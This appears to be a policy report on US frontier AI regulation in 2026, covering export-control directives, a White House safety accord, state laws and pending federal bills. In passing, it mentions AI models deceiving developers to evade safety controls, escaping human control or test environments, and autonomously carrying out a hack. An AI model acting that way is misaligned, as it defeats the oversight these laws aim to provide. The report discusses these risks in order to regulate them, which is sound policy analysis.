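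For a developer with a model that is good at hacking, this can feel like a licensing system. The developer shows officials the model, waits, accepts limits on who gets it first, and then releases it more widely. But no law requires the developer to go through the review. The system also lacks features that licensing laws usually have, such as published criteria, a deadline for the government's answer and a right of appeal.

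The evidence for calling it an approval system is strong but narrow. It consists mainly of one directive, one company's staged release and one official's warning, all from June and July and all about cyber capabilities. It supports the claim that the government can stop a release it considers dangerous. It is much less clear whether officials would act the same way against a model with other dangerous abilities, or against a company with better connections.

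### The September order and the company accord

On September 29 Trump signed an order and an accord with the companies, but neither imposed legal duties on developers.

The White House's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is mostly about vocabulary. It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026) and asked Congress to write the new terminology into law (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The order binds agencies and has no direct effect on what a company may build or release.

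The accord matters more for safety, though it is only a page long. Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal safety controls and monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

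The accord has no statutory basis and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also reported that the companies had already taken, or promised to take, some of the accord's steps. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

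The accord's signers agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws and regulations, which supports the prediction that Congress will ratify what the White House has arranged. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting with the executives. If Congress codified the steps, it would turn the companies' promises into legal duties and leave the design of the system largely unchanged.

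But the signers didn't commit to a bill or a date. On the same day, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for guardrails. Sacks and Amodei disagreed about whether a law should follow the accord. Basu reported that Sacks treated it as a success for Trump's approach, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

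### The Super Intelligence Force

At the September meeting, Trump said that about ten people would watch over the accord. On October 4 he announced the SI Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The June order also gave a leading role to an intelligence official.

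For two months the accord had no timetable. In early December the SI Force met the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed to, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
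- **By January 31, 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, because any company without an auditor on January 1 will have missed the December 31 deadline for hiring one. But the agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditors the same reason to be lenient that Bullock saw in the Illinois law.

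No statute gives the SI Force authority over AI companies. It can call meetings and publish promises, and its members run agencies that have their own powers. Companies may take its requests seriously because of those powers, especially after the Fable episode.

### What a company risks by refusing

None of the voluntary arrangements contains a legal penalty for companies that stay out, but the government can act against those companies in other ways.

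| What the government asks for | Legal penalty for refusing | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | None | Lost government advantages, or export controls |
| A pause before a release | None | Export controls, as happened to Anthropic |
| Compliance with an export license requirement | Civil and criminal penalties | The company must stop the restricted access, get a license or challenge the order |
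| The accord's audits and controls | None | Public criticism and worse relations with officials |

A company that skips the June review could lose substantial advantages. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such a company might find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity help early or become a trusted partner for other developers' models. These are lawyers' predictions, and officials haven't published a rule linking contracts to participation.

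Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far officials can go when a company refuses them. The company resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use of its models. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then labeled it a "supply chain risk", which led to several lawsuits between the two sides, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed agreements letting the Pentagon use their models. Although the dispute was about military use rather than safety testing, any developer deciding whether to refuse a pre-release review would probably consider it.

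A company risks the least by refusing if its model has no unusual cyber capabilities and it sells little to the government. A leading developer with a powerful model and many foreign users risks the most, because an export restriction can shut down its whole business in that model.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

The strongest legal objection is to the Fable letter, because it was the only measure that forced a company to act. The Commerce Department can control exports of technology, but critics doubt that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

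Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why using Fable may not count as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone has "released" the technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that merely having potential access to a technology isn't a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

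Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reveal what a model knows, access might amount to a release. The Harvard essay offers a counterexample from ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

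The restriction also didn't match the stated danger. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign spying some factual basis, but it found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds. Rozenshtein, a law professor, was less critical and judged the legal authority "plausible", though he thought the facts were murky.

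An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. The episode shows why a directive can be effective even when its legal authority is doubtful. It takes effect at once, while a lawsuit takes time, and the developer loses sales while it waits. A developer that sues must also keep dealing with the officials who may review its next model. For most companies, negotiating will be the better choice.

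### Secrecy and favoritism

Members of both parties questioned Kessler about the process at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies and should instead use public rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

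Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the Fable letter and said the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. His answer covered whether the bureau followed the required procedure, but not how a company could show that officials had made a mistake. He also said he expected more rules on frontier releases, though he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

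Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Critics of the June review have made similar complaints about secrecy. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The administration has a good reason to keep the tests classified, since they could show attackers which weaknesses to look for. That reason is weaker for procedural rules, such as how long a review takes and who makes the final decision.

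Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favoritism. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the June letter. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells AI services of its own. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He pointed to the Center as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

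The accord raises a related worry because Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the standards that his own company then promised to meet. The choice of trusted partners could also favor some businesses, because those partners get the most capable models before their competitors do. Nolan reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the August framework.

None of this proves that officials favored anyone. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks, even though Trump's allies dislike the company and its chief executive. But outsiders can't compare Anthropic's treatment with other developers' while the criteria and most of the evidence remain secret.

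### What a later president could undo

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and a new president could just as quickly revoke the June order and disband the SI Force. The companies could abandon the accord even sooner. Biden also relied on voluntary commitments. In 2023, he got leading developers to promise to test their systems before release. Levi and colleagues saw the June review as continuing that approach with a new focus on cybersecurity. The idea of voluntary testing has therefore survived a change of president, although the details depend on who is in office.

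The administration's defenders can answer that AI changes too fast to settle the details now, and that Congress can later codify whatever works. This is a reasonable argument for waiting a year or two, but it is less persuasive as a long-term plan, because a company deciding whether to invest in audits or secure testing wants to know whether the next president will still ask for them.

The power behind the Fable letter comes from the 2018 export control law, so later presidents will inherit it unless a court or Congress limits it. Presidents are therefore more likely to keep deciding which dangerous models can be released than to keep Trump's particular programs.

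The White House has much less power over state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order directed federal agencies to act against those laws but couldn't repeal them. Three months later, the White House asked Congress to override them.

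## The case that the states will set the rules

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws, though the White House had asked it to. People who expect the states to set the rules think Congress will keep passing narrow AI laws without overriding the state ones, and that the laws of a few large states will serve as the national standard by default.

In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Whatever the senators' reasons, Jackson (2025) wrote in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, the "inescapable consequence" was that many jurisdictions would go on regulating AI in different ways. Chelsea Canada, who follows technology policy for the National Conference of State Legislatures, said the lack of movement in Congress was a key driver of state lawmaking, according to PYMNTS. She compared it with data privacy, where many states wrote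 their own laws because there was no federal standard. A magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also called the states the leaders in AI regulation.

Some state lawmakers would rather not regulate AI first. AI bills promoted by Florida Governor Ron DeSantis struggled in the state House, whose speaker, Danny Perez, said he preferred to let federal regulators go first, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

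### What Congress has enacted

Congress has passed a good deal of AI legislation, but very little of it regulates companies. Counts of federal AI laws vary widely because researchers count different things. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts each AI-related section of a large bill separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts a large bill only once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) includes only laws with direct or indirect implications for private AI developers and the businesses that use their systems.

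| Who counted | Period | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | January 2020 to March 2025 | 147 provisions or laws | Not counted |
| Stanford HAI | 2016 to 2025 | 25 laws | 150 laws in 2025 alone |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023 to 2025 | 1 law | 27 laws in 14 states |

Defense bills account for 111 of the 147 items. The other 36 come from 19 laws, some mainly about subjects such as energy conservation or airports. Even the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of a defense bill.

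The Emerging Technology Observatory found in a companion analysis that most of the 147 require studies, fund research and training, or bring officials and outside experts together. One lets the Pentagon fund classes in AI and other technical subjects for high school students in a military training program. Another requires the Coast Guard to keep assessing uncrewed vessels. Very few set requirements that AI systems must meet.

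The defense act signed in December 2025 added 37 more AI sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. One gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. Another created a committee of defense leaders to plan for AI approaching human-level general ability, though its work ends in December 2027. A third lets the Treasury Department stop Americans from making certain investments in sensitive technologies, including AI. That section shows that Congress can use a defense bill to control private conduct, but it restricts investors and does not set rules for how American developers test models.

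The Future of Privacy Forum's count includes only one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a report. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, the Justice Department prosecutes the crimes, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties, and platforms had until May 2026 to comply.

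In *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law*, Tikhonovsky called the act the first US law to substantially regulate a type of AI-generated content and noted that it passed almost unanimously. Congress can therefore write binding AI rules when the harm is easy to understand and nobody wants to defend it. Frontier AI is harder to regulate because lawmakers disagree about how dangerous it is and powerful companies would bear the cost of the rules.

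### The eleven bills of summer 2026

The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on June 25, 2026, most of them unanimously. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), one would write the Center into law. Another, approved 29–0, would make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Several would have NIST develop voluntary guidance, such as a program for tracking flaws in AI systems, and others would support AI education and training. None would require a frontier developer to test a model or report on it.

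Even these bills caused friction between the parties. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said she didn't offer her amendment because the Republican majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had blocked several of her party's priorities, but she hoped the House would take up all ten bills before this Congress ends, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026).

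Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House then went home early and stayed away until after the midterm elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. Eleven days later, in the Senate's last week before the elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before November, a "relatively toothless" bill on consumers' electricity costs.

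None of the eleven is known to have reached the floor since, though the House has time for minor bills. *Text of Bills for the Week of Dec. 7, 2026* (2026), the agenda that House leaders first published on December 2, included bills on a veterans' clinic and the names of about a dozen post offices, all under suspension of the rules. An AI bill with unanimous committee support could pass the same way.

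It would still need Senate approval. The House has already passed at least two modest AI bills for small businesses, and both went on to the Senate. The House approved the AI for Main Street Act by 395 votes to 14, according to wtfvote.us' *AI for Main Street Act*. In February 2026 it passed a bill directing NIST to provide small firms with AI resources, according to Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*.

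### What California, New York and Illinois require

State legislatures enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Fourteen of the laws regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and Republicans fully control eight of the states that passed them. But only 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July 1, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, thought federal pressure might have discouraged some states.

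Very few states regulate frontier models, and Democrats lead all of those that do. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act later that year. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. Connecticut has adopted only one part of this approach, which protects frontier developers' employees if they report dangers.

The three main laws have much in common, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained. All of them define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold that Biden's order used. They are concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident involving such a model causes deaths, serious injuries or property damage on a large scale. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeds a set level. The main duties are:

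- **A published safety framework.** A large developer must explain how it decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects the model's weights and who inside the company is responsible.
- **A report on each new frontier model.** The developer publishes this by the time it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses, restrictions and the results of risk assessments.
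- **Incident reports.** The developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The differences are mostly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Not yet in effect in July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
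| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filings on the company's ownership | None | Required | Required |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's attorney general can also sue, while the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers and can write some rules. The Illinois act also sets penalties but, as Bullock pointed out, doesn't expressly let any agency fill in the details.

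These laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must describe its safety practices and follow the reporting rules, but it doesn't need a state's permission to release a model. Only Illinois would require someone outside the company to check what the developer has written.

### How one state's law can govern a company nationwide

A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country. Training a separate version for California would be extremely expensive and would serve little purpose, because SB 53 regulates how the company manages its models, wherever its customers live. Customers in any state can read the safety framework a company posts on its website, and an Illinois audit would examine safety practices that users in all 50 states depend on.

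When state rules differ, a company can often satisfy them all by following the strictest. A developer covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws could plan to report every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if someone might die. It would then meet New York's and Illinois's deadline even for incidents that California would let it report after two weeks. Three states can therefore set a national practice without any action by the other 47.

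A company could avoid those states' rules only by giving up business there. Most frontier developers can't realistically do that in California, where most of their employees live.

The effect is weaker for rules about how people use AI. A company can show a warning or turn off a chatbot feature just for users in one state, so a strict chatbot law in Utah doesn't have to change anything for users in Nevada. States can therefore set national rules more easily for developing models than for using them.

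State laws also may not last. In 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad laws against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and housing. According to Stanford HAI, legislators tried to narrow it in 2025 and then postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026. They later replaced it with a much weaker law. Babwah Brennen described 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad laws of this kind. A national standard that rests on three states could shrink if one of them weakened or repealed its law.

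### Whether states can do the work

Bullock admires the three frontier laws but doubts that states have the expertise to get much out of them. The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and auditors to have "demonstrated competence". In financial auditing, phrases like these refer to long-established professional rules. Auditing a frontier developer's safety work is much newer, so the same words leave an auditor free to decide what to examine and how thoroughly. That freedom adds to Bullock's worry that auditors will be too lenient with the developers who pay them.

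Bullock doesn't think better drafting would have solved this. Writing detailed audit rules and enforcing them against technology companies in other states takes staff and experience that Illinois doesn't have. New York's Department of Financial Services can at least write some rules, but Bullock expects practical and constitutional limits on how closely it can supervise software companies in California.

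Bullock's example from California is Elon Musk's xAI. SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover but sets no minimum quality, so a company can comply without writing anything informative. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could threaten human existence, yet xAI published a document that describes its precautions only in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do. This weakens the claim that states are setting a national standard, because the minimum that binds every company may be very low.

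Defenders of the state laws can reply that a thin public document is better than none. Anyone can now compare xAI's framework with its competitors' frameworks, and state legislators who dislike what they find can amend the law more easily than Congress could. Virginia is already studying whether to license private auditors, which could address his worry about lenient auditors.

The states' laws also have legal force that the White House's arrangements lack. Illinois would legally require large developers to undergo the outside audits that companies promised in September's accord. Federal agencies have more expertise, but they can't enforce audits that no federal law requires.

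Bullock's objection is strongest when it comes to judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. That can require classified information and scarce technical staff, and no state has resources comparable to the NSA's. When officials decided in June that Fable 5 should come offline, they used a federal power. The states are better placed to make companies disclose what they are doing, which requires much less expertise.

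The states have already influenced Congress on AI. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft also used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports. The sponsors then drew the FRONTIER Act from that draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). If Congress passes a frontier AI law, some of its text may come from California's law, even if the federal law stops California from enforcing its own version.

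## What the frontier AI bills would do

The main federal proposals would impose duties much like those in the state laws, and most would also give the government the power to stop a dangerous model, which the state laws do not. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward six such proposals, and Trahan had rewritten one of them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would check developers | Who could stop a model |
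|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department | The law itself would bar release by a developer that refused testing |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed private auditors | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Obernolte and two other Republicans, Trahan and two other Democrats | Private auditors, with federal licenses for those that check the biggest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
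| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Cantwell (D) | Government and independent experts | A model would need a successful independent audit before release |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Trahan (D) | Private auditors | The government |
| SAFE AI Act, draft, December 2026 | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff (D) | Private auditors | The government, which would have to approve each release |

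### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft is 269 pages long, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and much of it does not concern frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists sections on AI education, cybersecurity and employment statistics. One section would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

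The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is classed as "large".

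Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it released the model. It would also have to tell the Center about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor licensed by the Center.

The framework would have to address catastrophic risk, which the draft defines narrowly. A risk counts only if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause this harm by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants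 would fall outside the definition.

Fines under the draft could reach $1 million a day for each violation. IAPP's *A View from DC* contrasted this with the caps in the state laws. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million under the draft, but at most $1 million in California. For a company with annual revenue of $8 billion, $30 million is still less than half a percent of that revenue.

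The draft's main weakness is that officials would learn about dangerous models without gaining any power to act on them. The summary from Trahan's office mentions no power to stop a release, so an official alarmed by an incident report would have to rely on another law, such as export controls.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Scott Franklin, one of the four, said the bill targeted only "the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

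The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers by how much they spend on AI as well as by revenue. It counts both over the previous 36 months and has three tiers:

- **Frontier developer:** any company that has trained, or started training, a frontier model, whatever its revenue.
- **Large frontier developer:** more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending.
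- **Very large frontier developer:** more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

Developers in each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours instead of 15 days. These incidents now include a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

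Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework that met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they followed it. They would have to register with the Under Secretary and name their main owners. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they would submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A company can use a model in its own research long before selling it, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that period.

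Unlike the June draft, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", subject to time limits and court review. Ted Lieu argued for a similar power after OpenAI models carried out a hack autonomously, saying that the government needed clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*.

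The FRONTIER Act would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations, $10,000 a day for failing to register, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A person who willfully defied an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. The US attorney general could sue over most violations, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive developers' reports.

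Two details make the bill weaker than it first looks. It does not protect whistleblowers, whereas the June draft offered reinstatement and double back pay to employees who suffered retaliation. It also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

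In November Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte, though Hashim and colleagues reported that the two were still talking. The revision doesn't override stronger state laws. It still relies on private auditors and lets the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues considered it the least prescriptive of the three newest bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

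### How an audit would work

The July bill's most detailed provisions apply to very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a federal license. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and other precautions were good enough, while the yearly audit of large developers checks only whether a company follows its own framework.

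The bill defines "good enough" as precautions that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is, but it gives no formula. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such chances to within two percentage points, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about the same model.

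The process has six steps:

1. **Licensing.** An applicant gives the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will decide what a developer must fix. It also has to show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. **Hiring.** A very large developer chooses a licensed IVO and hires it for continuing work.
3. **Access.** The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. It can impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO must describe in its report any serious limits on what it could see.
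4. **Assessment.** At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
5. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response, including that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.
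6. **Referral.** If the IVO decides at any point that a model's weak precautions pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then considers an emergency order.

The IVO must also send a supplementary report within seven days if it learns something that overturns an earlier favorable finding. A developer that retrained a model shortly after passing an assessment couldn't rely on the old result for the rest of the six months.

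If an IVO recommends limiting a model's ability to write attack code and the developer refuses, the IVO can't order the change. It can record in its opinion, which the Under Secretary will see, that the refusal leaves the public inadequately protected. The developer faces fines if it withholds records, misses a deadline or lies about what it has done, but the bill doesn't clearly penalize it for openly rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the licensing rules, which must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the refusal also violated the developer's own framework, the attorney general could seek fines and a court order for that violation.

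Only an emergency order would take the model off the market, and the Secretary may issue one only if the danger is "present or impending". The Secretary may also decline to act on a referral. A model that had poor precautions but posed no imminent danger could therefore stay on sale while the company and its auditor argued.

The bill partly addresses Bullock's worry about lenient auditors. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest. An IVO can also lose its license if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put any problems it finds in writing. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The risk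 of losing its license would therefore be an IVO's main reason to be careful.

The assessments would also begin slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Existing very large developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an IVO, and the IVO would have up to six months to deliver a report. Even if officials licensed an IVO on the day the rules came out, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

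### SAFE, MONITOR and the other stronger proposals

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and released a discussion draft about two weeks later. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Unlike that bill, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally.

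Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposed civil penalties for violations. The Secretary's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

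Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under its licensing regime, developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organizations would do the evaluation. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect make a legal requirement of what the Trump administration already does informally.

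The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out principles, not yet a bill, from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. NIST would write measurable standards covering dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape secure test environments. A developer couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, which places the plan between an audit law and a license. The standards would be stricter for models that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, and NIST would write separate ones for open-source models.

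The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is older and simpler. As introduced in September 2025, it would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that didn't cooperate couldn't release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did badly in the tests, unless Congress later gave the department more power.

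Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most restrictive bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would immediately pause advanced AI development and ban systems that people can't fully control. It would also outlaw models with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November 2026 article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The other proposals all assume that companies will keep building more capable models, but differ on what conditions to set.

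### Two developers compared

Two hypothetical companies show how much depends on the thresholds. Northgate has $8 billion in revenue and has spent $12 billion on AI. Larkspur, a startup funded mostly by investors, has $60 million in revenue and has spent $1.2 billion on AI. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. For simplicity, the figures cover the past 36 months, and all the revenue came in the last calendar year.

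| | Northgate, June draft | Northgate, July bill | Larkspur, June draft | Larkspur, July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Large | Very large | Frontier developer | Large |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Audit of whether it follows its framework | Twice a year | Yearly | No | Yearly |
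| Check on whether its precautions are adequate | Twice a year | At least twice a year | No | No |
| Registration of main owners | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Possible emergency order | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Larkspur is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act because it passes both of the bill's tests, with more than $50 million in revenue and more than $1 billion in AI spending. The Great American AI Act uses only revenue, and Larkspur would need more than $500 million in one year to count as large, over eight times what it earns. If Larkspur had earned its $60 million evenly over three years, at $20 million a year, the Great American AI Act wouldn't have covered it, but the FRONTIER Act would still have treated it as large.

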